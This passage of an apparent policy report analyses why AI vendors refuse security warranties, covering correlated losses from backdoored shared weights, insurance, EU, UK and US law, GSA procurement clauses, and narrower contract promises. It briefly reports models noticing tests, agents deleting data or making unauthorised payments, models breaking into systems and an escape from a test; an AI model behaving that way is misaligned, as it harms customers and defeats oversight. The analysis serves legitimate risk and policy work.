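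## Cost, liability and insurance

Nobody can inspect a large model and rule out a backdoor, and no vendor can stop every prompt injection. These limits justify caution but don't fully explain why vendors refuse to promise that a model is secure, because vendors make large promises about other things they cannot check. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be sure that their training data and all their models' future output are free of copyright infringement, but both defend paying customers against infringement claims without counting the cost towards their liability caps.

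### Why vendors accept copyright claims

Copyright promises spread quickly. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google as companies that already protected customers when Anthropic followed near the end of 2023. Competition was probably a major reason, since a corporate buyer choosing between two similar models would prefer the one that came with a legal defence. The protection generally excluded users of free versions. Judging by their standard terms, vendors do not appear to be competing in the same way to offer protection against hidden behaviour.

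Copyright claims can be large. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors over its alleged use of pirated books in training, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Its lawyers had warned the court of "potentially business-threatening" damages. The settlement equals about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* puts at $4.6 billion. Copyright risks are also concentrated, because every customer uses a model trained on the same books.

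Copyright indemnities and security warranties differ most in who pays if the vendor promises nothing. The authors sued Anthropic, not its customers, so Anthropic would have had to pay them even without an indemnity. The indemnity adds only copyright owners' claims against customers. When a retailer's model leaks a shopper's address or approves a false refund, the loss falls first on the retailer, and without a warranty most of it stays there. A security warranty would therefore move new losses onto the vendor.

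Vendors also control how a copyright claim ends. Anthropic's terms let it choose the lawyers and the strategy, and the customer can reject a settlement only if it would require the customer to admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing duty. This protects Anthropic, because a customer's poor defense could lead to a ruling on training data that hurts Anthropic's whole business. If an infringement claim looks likely, OpenAI can buy the rights, change the service, or cancel the contract and refund what the customer has prepaid. Vendors have no equivalent remedy once a fraudster has read a leaked address.

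Finally, the copyright promises exclude most harm that the customer helped cause. Anthropic excludes claims arising from the customer's own inputs or from combining its services with other companies' technology. OpenAI excludes output that the customer knew was likely to infringe, and output from fine-tuning files that the customer had no right to use.

If a vendor copied Anthropic's exclusions into a security indemnity, it would cover almost nothing the retailer worried about. The fraudster's email would count as the retailer's input, because the retailer submitted it to the model. The leak would also arise from connecting the model to a customer database that the vendor did not supply.

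Narrower exclusions are possible. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed in a contract filed with its 2025 stock-market documents to cover a customer against outsiders' claims over security incidents, except to the extent that the customer or its users caused them. But that promise covered a cloud service that CoreWeave runs, and investigators can often establish whether a thief got in through the supplier's systems or with a customer's stolen password. If the email model follows a fraudster's instructions, the vendor can blame the retailer for giving it the customer records, and the retailer can blame the model for following the instructions. Both would be partly right, and the same dispute would follow every incident.

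### One flaw and a thousand customers

A warranty on a model exposes the vendor to correlated losses, meaning many losses from a single cause, because thousands of customers may use the same weights. If those weights contain a backdoor, an absolute warranty is false for all of them at once.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $60,000 a year, or $60 million in total. It warrants that its model has no hidden malicious behaviour and accepts full liability. Each customer has a 1% chance of being hit by a flaw in any year, and a customer that is hit loses $300,000. In one version, every customer has its own specially trained model and the flaws are independent. In the other, all the customers share one model, so a flaw hits all of them or none.

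| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fees | $60 million | $60 million |
| Expected annual loss | $3 million | $3 million |
| Most likely year | About 10 customers hit | No customers hit |
| Bad year | More than $6 million, less than once in 500 years | $300 million, once in 100 years |
| Expected annual loss if each claim is capped at a year's fees | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
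| Loss if all 1,000 customers are hit, with the cap | $60 million, practically impossible | $60 million, once in 100 years |

The expected loss is 5% of fees whether the flaws are independent or shared. With independent flaws, the vendor could raise its prices by about 5% and cover claims from the extra revenue almost every year. With a shared flaw, it would usually pay nothing, then owe five years' fees at once. The chance of that happening at least once in a decade is nearly 10%.

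Having more customers makes independent losses easier to predict, which is why insurers want many of them, but it does not help with a shared flaw. If the vendor doubled its customers to 2,000, its annual fees would rise to $120 million and the possible loss would rise to $600 million, which is still five years of fees.

A fraudster who knew the refund phrase might rob only 50 retailers before somebody noticed, causing $15 million in losses. But the warranty would also have been false for the other 950 customers, whose model had the same flaw. If each of them could recover a year's fees, the vendor would owe another $57 million, bringing the total to $72 million, more than its annual income.

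Correlated loss also affects ordinary software, since a virus in an installer reaches everyone who downloads it. Sellers accept that risk partly because they can find and remove most viruses, and partly because they limit the remedy to a repair or a refund. Correlated loss is therefore a better reason to cap liability than to refuse any promise. In the example, the capped warranty would cost the vendor 1% of its fees on average.

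The 1% chance in that calculation is invented, and with no record of past attacks, a vendor could not replace it with a reliable figure. If the true chance of a shared flaw were 10% a year, the capped warranty would cost 10% of fees and the full one 50%. A vendor that can't tell whether 1% or 10% is closer to the truth has a reason to refuse even when its best guess is low.

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The cause was legal rather than technical, but the event showed how quickly one cause can affect every customer. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude liability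 for suspensions of this kind and for those resulting from an attack on its services.

Central control can also limit the damage from a backdoor. A vendor that found one in a hosted model could switch the model off everywhere within hours, though its customers would lose the service. Copies of an open-weight model would keep running until each user learned of the backdoor and shut down their copy.

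A promise that a model has no vulnerabilities would further expose a vendor to liability, because its rivals could look for breaches. In June, Fortune (2026) described a dispute over vulnerabilities in Fable that Amazon had raised with the US government. Some observers thought Amazon was genuinely alarmed, and others pointed out that it sells competing models. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. That answer helps in a public argument, but if Anthropic had warranted that the model had no vulnerabilities, even minor ones would have breached the warranty, and each of its customers could have made a claim based on a competitor's report.

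### What insurers cover

Companies usually insure against rare, large losses. Insurers rely on the same arithmetic as the vendor in the example, so they also handle independent losses well and shared ones badly.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

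Other insurers sell cover made for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy developed by Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI systems. The policy covers damages and legal costs when somebody sues over an AI tool that has performed worse than expected. In the Financial Times' example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

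Insurers can offer this kind of cover because they can measure a model's accuracy before setting a price. This cover would do little about the refund backdoor. If a retailer's model handled a million emails a year and the fraudster sent 50 containing the secret phrase, the false refunds would lower its accuracy by 0.005 percentage points. The model would still meet its performance guarantee, so the insurer would owe nothing.

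AI companies have had trouble finding enough cover. OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that a business owns to insure itself, according to one person quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it had insurance and did not have a captive. A captive sets aside the parent company's own money for future losses, so if a shared flaw produced claims larger than the captive's funds, the parent would have to pay the rest.

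Anthropic warned in its IPO filing, published on 26 October 2026, that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The failure of one retailer's email model would be far less serious. But a vendor that gave every customer an uncapped warranty on its model could face many modest losses that add up to a very large one, and might find no insurer willing to cover it.

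### What Anthropic tells investors about vulnerabilities

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus for investors. Anthropic filed an amended prospectus on 2 November 2026. Press accounts of the October filing, and of a draft that Reuters saw earlier that month, describe risks that are directly relevant to a warranty.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns Of 'Unknown Legal Risks' From Rogue AI Agents* reports that, according to the draft, security vulnerabilities, errors and misaligned behaviour could lead AI agents to delete data or make unauthorised payments. Anthropic also warned in the draft that models may notice when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". That would weaken even a modest warranty based on test results, because a model that behaved well during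 the tests might behave differently for the retailer.

The October filing made similar admissions. Anthropic may not fully understand why its models sometimes behave as they do, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Its safeguards against misuse may become outdated, attackers may get around them, and someone may accidentally disable them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also warned, according to CBS News, that AI systems that help build their successors could copy flaws into later models, and that such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". A flaw copied this way would affect later customers as well as current ones, so replacing the old model would not end the vendor's exposure.

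Customers could sue Anthropic over an agent's actions even if they had configured and supervised the agent themselves, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. The company acknowledged that the limits in its contract terms may not prove "enforceable or adequate" after a serious incident. Whether the law will treat AI agents as products, services or something else is also unsettled. A vendor that cannot yet measure its liabilities is unlikely to add to them by making voluntary promises.

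The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are not estimates of how likely each harm is. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. But some of the warnings describe things that had already happened, such as Claude models breaking into other organisations' systems. If Anthropic had warranted its models free of vulnerabilities, a customer's lawyer could have cited the prospectus as evidence that the company had broken that promise.

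### The case against blanket disclaimers

Critics object that vendors advertise their models as safe for business and then disclaim responsibility for them. A buyer who has seen a vendor's published scores for resisting attacks may be surprised to find no security warranty for the model in the contract. A vendor can fairly reply that a test score is not a promise of perfection. That is a reason to refuse an absolute warranty, but not to refuse all responsibility for the score it advertised.

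A second objection is that the risk stays with the people least able to examine the model. In September 2025, Anthropic released a feature that let Claude create files and gave it some internet access. The company warned that the feature "may put your data at risk" and told users to monitor chats closely. An expert quoted on SoylentNews (2025) called this "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users". Anthropic had also isolated business customers' workspaces from one another, limited how long tasks could run, and set up continuing security tests. Still, according to its own documentation, an attacker could add instructions "inconspicuously", and an ordinary user watching a chat would have difficulty noticing them.

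Vendors argue that customers control much of the risk because they set the model's permissions, and that the vendor may not know what the model is being used for. A buyer can recover under a warranty even if it was careless, so a retailer with an unlimited warranty could connect the model to all its records and still recover its whole loss. The retailer would therefore have less reason to be careful.

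The third objection is that limiting a vendor's liability weakens its incentive to spend on security. Suppose the invented vendor could halve the chance of the shared flaw, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending an extra $1 million a year on security. Customers' expected losses would fall by $1.5 million a year, so the spending would be worthwhile overall. Under an unlimited warranty, the vendor would save that $1.5 million and would have reason to spend the money. It would save only $300,000 under a warranty capped at a year's fees, and nothing in claims if it disclaimed everything.

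Reputation can fill some of this gap. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, according to International Business Times UK, so they could leave after a scandal. If a flaw cost the hypothetical vendor all its customers for five years, it would lose $300 million in fees, and halving the chance of that would be worth $1.5 million a year. If only a tenth of its customers left for one year, halving the chance would be worth $30,000 a year. Reputation also works only if customers find out what happened. A retailer that had paid 50 false refunds might never learn that the model's weights were the cause.

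The vendors' best argument against an unlimited warranty is its effect on price. A vendor sells the same model to a poet and a bank, and knows little about what either could lose. If it charged both for an unlimited warranty, the poet would be paying for the bank's risk. The bank knows its own exposure and can buy insurance to match, if an insurer will sell it. Anthropic's terms call the limits on liability an "essential basis of the bargain", which implies that the price would be higher without them.

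That argument would be stronger if small buyers could pay more for a warranty. The US government obtained extra warranties from Anthropic, and the company's five largest customers, which provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, can presumably negotiate too. But a retailer spending $60,000 a year generally has to accept the standard terms or buy elsewhere, and other vendors' terms are much the same. For small buyers, the vendors' reasoning supports a cap and an exclusion for customers' own mistakes, but gives much less support to offering no security warranty on the model at any price.

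## Where the law limits a vendor's disclaimer

A small buyer that cannot negotiate a security warranty still has some rights that a standard contract cannot remove. Most of these rights protect consumers or give powers to regulators, so the retailer gets less from them than its own shoppers do. The European Union has gone furthest, but no law there requires a product to be free of flaws.

| EU law | Who can use it | Standard of security | Applies from |
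|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive | Consumers | Normal for products of that type | January 2022 |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | European Commission | "Adequate" | August 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | People who suffer certain kinds of harm | What people are entitled to expect | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | National regulators, and consumer groups in court | "Appropriate", with no "known exploitable" vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027, but reporting since 11 September 2026 |
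| AI Act, high-risk systems | National regulators | "Appropriate" | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its stated aim is for products to reach the market "with fewer vulnerabilities". Its detailed requirements, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025), are similarly modest. A manufacturer must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, provide "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and, where applicable, sell the product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

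The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, but it does not define "known". This seldom matters with ordinary software. If a company in 2028 sells an installed program containing the old version of Diffusers, whose flaws Hugging Face fixed in 2026, it is in breach because those flaws are public and attackers can use them. An "as is" clause in its contract is no defence. The company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money would go to the retailer.

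But a vendor does not break this rule by selling a poisoned model if nobody knows about the refund backdoor, just as it would not break a warranty limited to known vulnerabilities. If somebody finds the backdoor during the support period, the vendor must deal with it without delay. That period lasts at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. The vendor might have to retrain or withdraw the model to deal with a backdoor in the weights.

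Prompt injection is a difficult case because every vendor knows about it and attackers can use it. Read literally, the rule would ban any installed product in which a language model reads strangers' text. Regulators are unlikely to go that far, since the rule depends on the risk assessment and applies only "where applicable". But vendors cannot simply declare the problem unfixable. In non-binding guidance on the Act published in July 2026, the European Commission accepts that nobody can eliminate all risk, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It expects manufacturers to judge the remaining risk by the Act's standard, not by their own costs or commercial strategy. If the available measures are not enough, a manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The seller of an email product might therefore have to stop the model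 from sending replies without staff approval.

It is also unclear when the duty applies. The rule covers products when they are "made available", and Orrick notes that every later download of the same version counts as making it available. On that reading, a vendor would breach the rule in 2029 if customers could still download a version whose flaw became public in 2028. However, the Act generally requires manufacturers to meet its standards when they first place a product on the market, which suggests that the vendor would not be in breach.

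Manufacturers already have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about either. Nobody has yet settled whether one successful prompt injection triggers this duty.

### Hosted and open-weight models under the Act

The Act applies to software that users run themselves, so it usually leaves out a model that customers reach only over a network. It does cover remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer designed that processing or took responsibility for it. One of the Act's examples is a phone app that depends on its maker's own online service.

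Whether the Act covers the retailer's model depends on who built it and how the retailer uses it. If one company made both an email program installed on the retailer's computers and the hosted model behind it, the Act covers both. If the program's maker rents the model from another vendor, the Act covers the program but probably not the model, because it excludes cloud services that the manufacturer isn't responsible for designing. If the retailer uses a hosted model through a web page, the Act probably does not apply. A separate directive requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage risks to their own networks, which helps protect against thieves but does little to control how a model responds to a fraudster's email.

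Open-weight models fall outside the Act's main duties if they qualify as free and open-source software and their developers make no money from them. To qualify, a model needs openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Mistral's Apache licence gives those rights. Meta's Llama 4 licence probably does not, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. It is also debatable whether weights count as source code when the training data stays secret.

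Orrick explains that a company offering free and paid versions of open-source software has a manufacturer's duties for the paid version and the lighter duties of a "steward" for the free one. But free software can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other services. A developer that gives away a model's weights and sells hosted access to the same model could therefore argue that it has only the lighter duties, but a regulator could disagree.

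Someone who builds a free model into a commercial product must check the model with due care and make the whole product comply. A software company that fine-tuned a free model and sold the result could therefore have greater obligations to the retailer's regulator than the model's original developer. A retailer that fine-tuned a free model for its own use would not be selling a product.

### Compensation for consumers

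The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, whether people install it or use it through the cloud, so hosted models are included. Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract. EU countries had to adopt the rules in their own law by 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to products that reached the market earlier.

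Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If a woman's AI assistant read an email containing hidden instructions and deleted her family photographs, she could sue the assistant's developer. If the same email made the retailer's model delete a year of order records, the retailer could not claim under the directive. It could not claim for false refunds either. A shopper whose address leaked would need to rely on data-protection law, because a leak does not destroy the data.

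A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account. The claimant doesn't have to show that anybody meant harm, so she would avoid the dispute over intent that surrounds DeepSeek's R1. The manufacturer owes the same compensation even if a hacker was partly to blame. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely.

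Manufacturers are not liable for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time, although countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. A vendor whose model had a well-hidden backdoor would cite the research on undetectable backdoors. The defence would be much weaker for prompt injection, since vendors publish their own models' failure rates against it.

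The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, so a person harmed by a paid product containing a free model could still sue the seller.

The older Digital Content Directive also gives consumers a contractual right to the security that is normal for the type of product and that they can reasonably expect. An "as is" clause cannot remove this right unless the consumer specifically accepts a particular shortcoming. But if every comparable assistant sometimes obeys hidden instructions, a supplier could argue that such failures are normal.

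### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming threats specific to AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Security must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the measures need not succeed every time.

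An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties by a year or more. They begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The retailer's email model would not normally count as high-risk. When a provider builds a high-risk system on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on what information and help the model's vendor will supply. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from this rule, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

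The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and give "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" to each model and the computers that hold it. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The protection requirement is mainly meant to keep thieves and intruders away from the weights, and it applies to open-weight models too. Developers owe these duties to the regulator, so a customer cannot sue for breach of contract when a vendor falls short.

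Under the existing text, a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act generally also meets those in Article 15 of the AI Act. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the two acts fit together.

### Implied warranties and reasonable terms

American law gives business buyers little protection from a disclaimer. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. A seller can exclude it with a conspicuous clause that mentions "merchantability", or usually by selling the goods "as is". Courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but a hosted model looks more like a service, so the warranty may not apply to it at all.

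The code is stricter about promises the seller made. If a description or factual claim becomes part of the bargain, it is an express warranty, and a general disclaimer does not cancel it. Vendors therefore include a clause stating that the signed contract is the whole agreement, which can keep claims made in a sales presentation out of a dispute. The code also lets sellers exclude liability for lost profits unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which courts rarely find in contracts between businesses. A federal law bars sellers who give written warranties on consumer products from disclaiming implied warranties, but it covers only physical goods.

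Judges in England have more discretion. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability for breach only if the limit is reasonable. The judge considers what the parties knew when they made the contract, which of them had more bargaining power and whether the buyer could have gone elsewhere. If the contract caps liability at a fixed sum, the judge also considers the seller's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

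Whether courts enforce a software supplier's liability limits depends heavily on who the parties are. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), a program overstated the number of local taxpayers and cost the council more than £1 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 although it had £50 million of insurance, and the courts refused to enforce the cap. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits because experienced businesses with similar bargaining power had negotiated the deal.

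The retailer's position is closer to the council's than to Watford's, because it had to accept the vendor's terms and other vendors offered much the same. But the vendor could show that insurers are reluctant to cover AI and that it had warned the retailer by publishing its test results. Even if the retailer won, a judge would only strike out the limit. The retailer would still need a broken promise to sue on, and the act does not create a security warranty where the contract has none. English law implies a duty of reasonable care into contracts for services, which might help if the vendor had skipped obvious tests, but a careful vendor could meet that duty and still supply a backdoored model.

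An American vendor may avoid the act's main controls, which do not apply when English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it. If foreign law governs the contract, the controls apply only in limited cases, such as when the vendor imposed that law mainly to evade them. Consumers are better protected, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 entitles them to paid digital content of satisfactory quality and the supplier cannot exclude that right.

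### Misleading claims and the California lawsuit

A disclaimer offers less protection against liability for false statements. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business that persuades a customer to sign by making a false statement of fact must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. It can exclude this liability only if the exclusion is reasonable, and it cannot exclude liability for its own fraud. US courts are also reluctant to let a contract protect a party that lied deliberately, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text.

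A model vendor takes a legal risk if it tells a buyer that its model "stops" prompt injection. It is fairly safe if it reports that 2.0% of attacks in a named test succeeded, because that statement can be true even if the buyer later suffers an attack. These rules therefore give vendors another reason to publish narrow figures and avoid broad assurances.

Disclaimers do not bind people who never signed the contract. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and now runs its most advanced training without live internet access. That reduces the chance of another attack but does not settle what the company should have done before July. No court has ruled on the claim. If California wins, vendors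 will have a reason to improve their safeguards that no customer contract can remove. However, a ruling about an escape from a test would not decide who pays for the retailer's false refunds.

### The US government as a buyer

Governments can also write protections into the contracts they sign. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, spent 2026 drafting a clause for AI purchases. The clause overrides the vendor's terms where they conflict, so it could have required a promise that no vendor gives in its standard contract.

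GSA published the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, a revised draft on 17 June, and the final clause on 28 September. The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, with two exceptions | When the government is buying a system with a language model as a material feature, and its data goes into or comes out of the model |
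| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Maximise use of US-controlled models, with foreign components allowed if they bring no security or foreign-control risk | Maximise use of US-controlled models, and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Commercial efforts | Contractor must "ensure" it | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies' models | Contractor responsible for their compliance | Due diligence in choosing and overseeing suppliers | Best efforts to vet subcontractors |
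| Cost of removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the order |

The March draft does not require vendors to promise that a model is free of backdoors, malicious code or vulnerabilities. It requires "reasonable" safeguards for government data, notice of security incidents within 72 hours, and notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails. The June draft does not appear to require such a promise either. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) does not list one among the draft's requirements, and neither does Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The trade groups that objected to the draft paragraph by paragraph complained about much milder duties.

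Crowell & Moring reports that the agency asked the public whether the June draft dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models, which somebody could covertly change to affect the government's data or decisions. Both drafts also restricted what contractors could deliberately put into a model, but these restrictions concerned politics. The June version forbade contractors to intentionally introduce partisan or ideological judgements through training data, fine-tuning or other methods. The drafts could have used almost the same wording to ban knowingly planting backdoors.

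### Industry's objections and the final clause

The June draft's rule on foreign components came closest to an absolute security promise, and industry objected to it. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, argued that any software may ship with unknown vulnerabilities, so no contractor could guarantee that a component brings no security risk. It asked for a test based on the likelihood and consequences of harm. It also argued that a contractor cannot audit how another company trained an open-weight model, so it cannot certify that the model has no deliberate ideological bias. The same argument would apply to a promise that a model has no backdoors.

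The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) added that most contractors only build on other companies' models and cannot inspect the training data. It also said that the leading model companies will not change their standard terms or sign assurances for each contract. The coalition suggested that GSA negotiate with those companies itself and publish a list of the ones it approves. Direct negotiation seems more likely to produce a warranty, since Anthropic has already given the government two promises that its ordinary customers do not get.

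The agency conceded a good deal. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the agency received more than 75 comments over the summer. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a policy that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause still overrides vendors' commercial terms.

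The accounts of the final clause in FedScoop, Mondaq and MeriTalk (*GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*) mention no promise about backdoors. Contractors must report any incident involving the model that may affect government data within 72 hours. They must also report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours, but only once they have actual knowledge of it. A contractor that never discovered a backdoor would therefore have nothing to report.

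The final clause also passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That makes sense for protecting data, but a company that trained an open-weight model and never saw the government's files would have no duties under the clause, although it had the best opportunity to plant a backdoor. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor remains responsible for third-party models it does not control. The contractor may show that it vetted its subcontractors by producing their written assurances and existing audit reports, neither of which would normally involve a search for backdoors.

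According to FedScoop, contractors need not pass the foreign-control rules down to models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. The exception does not cover models released with weights alone. This distinction is useful because investigators can at least search published training data for signs of poisoning.

The government also kept the right to run its own automated tests on a model and suspend its use at any time. That right may be worth more than a promise to a buyer with skilled testers, because the buyer can act before a loss. Such tests would still miss a backdoor if nobody tried its trigger.

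### Defence contracts

Congress dealt with poisoning more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write it into contracts. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering by adversaries and theft. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security that covers threats such as prompt injection. As in Europe, the law aims to reduce risks, and neither section requires a contractor to promise that a model has no backdoor or vulnerability.

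The same act requires the department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems and bars contractors from using them on its contracts, with some exceptions. The ban applies whether or not anyone at DeepSeek meant R1 to write worse code for Tibetan customers. It is easy to enforce because a contracting officer only has to find out who made the model.

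## Promises a vendor can keep

Neither the standard terms nor the law gives the retailer a general promise that its model is safe. Instead of an absolute warranty, the retailer's lawyer could ask the vendor for six narrower promises, each about something the vendor can check or does itself. The vendor could keep all six even if the model turned out to have a backdoor.

### Six sentences for a contract

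The vendor can make a strict promise about the files:

> Every model file we deliver matches the signed release listed in Schedule A. The files contain no executable code except the scripts and chat template listed there, and those contain no malicious code.

The retailer can check most of this itself by verifying the signature, confirming that the weights are in safetensors format and reading the listed scripts. An altered file or an unlisted script breaches the promise even if the vendor knew nothing about it. Schedule A should name the file format, to prevent later disputes about what counts as executable code. It should also name one version of the model. If the vendor hosts the model, it could promise that a customer's requests go to the listed release, but only an auditor with access to the vendor's systems could confirm this.

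A company knows what it decided to do, so it can answer for its own intentions without a knowledge qualifier. It needs one for everybody else:

> We have not deliberately given the model any hidden behaviour that could harm you. Our heads of training and security have asked their teams and know of nobody who has done so.

Naming two executives and requiring them to make inquiries settles the usual argument about whose knowledge counts. The contract should define "hidden" as anything the vendor left out of its documentation. A published policy of refusing to help with weapons would then not breach the promise, but an undisclosed instruction to refuse Falun Gong customers would. The retailer cannot check this promise before it signs. After a loss, it would need the vendor's training records and internal messages to prove a breach, and intent would be as hard to prove as in the DeepSeek dispute.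 The promise is still worth having, because a vendor that lied about it could lose the protection of its liability cap.

Vendors know about many weaknesses that they cannot fix, so they can promise disclosure more easily than absence:

> We have told you in writing about every serious vulnerability in the model that we know of, including how often attacks succeeded in our own tests.

The contract needs to define "serious", for example as any weakness that lets an outsider read customer data or trigger a payment. Before signing, the retailer can compare the vendor's list with its system card and published research. To prove a breach, the retailer would usually need an internal report that predates the contract and describes a flaw missing from the list. Since a seller is not liable for what it has disclosed, a vendor might write only that the model "may follow malicious instructions". Requiring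 the success rates makes such vague disclosure harder. A vendor that fears its customers will leak details of a flaw it has not fixed could describe the flaw's effects at once and hold back the method.

The promise about testing covers the vendor's work and not the result the retailer hopes for:

> Before release, we screened the training data and tested the model by the methods in Schedule B, with the results stated there.

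A backdoor that the screening missed would not breach this promise, but skipping a step or misreporting a result would. An auditor could inspect the vendor's screening logs. If the vendor shared its attack tests, the retailer could rerun them itself, even on a hosted model. Suppose the vendor reports that 2% of attacks succeeded, and the retailer reruns 500 of them chosen at random. The retailer should expect about ten successes. Thirteen would prove little, because chance would produce 13 or more about one time in five. Chance would produce 25 or more less than once in 10,000 tries. Schedule B should therefore state how large a gap counts as a breach.

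Flaws will turn up later, and the vendor can commit to dates:

> If we confirm a serious flaw that affects you, we will tell you within three days. Within 30 days, we will fix it, give you a safe way to keep working, or refund your unused fees.

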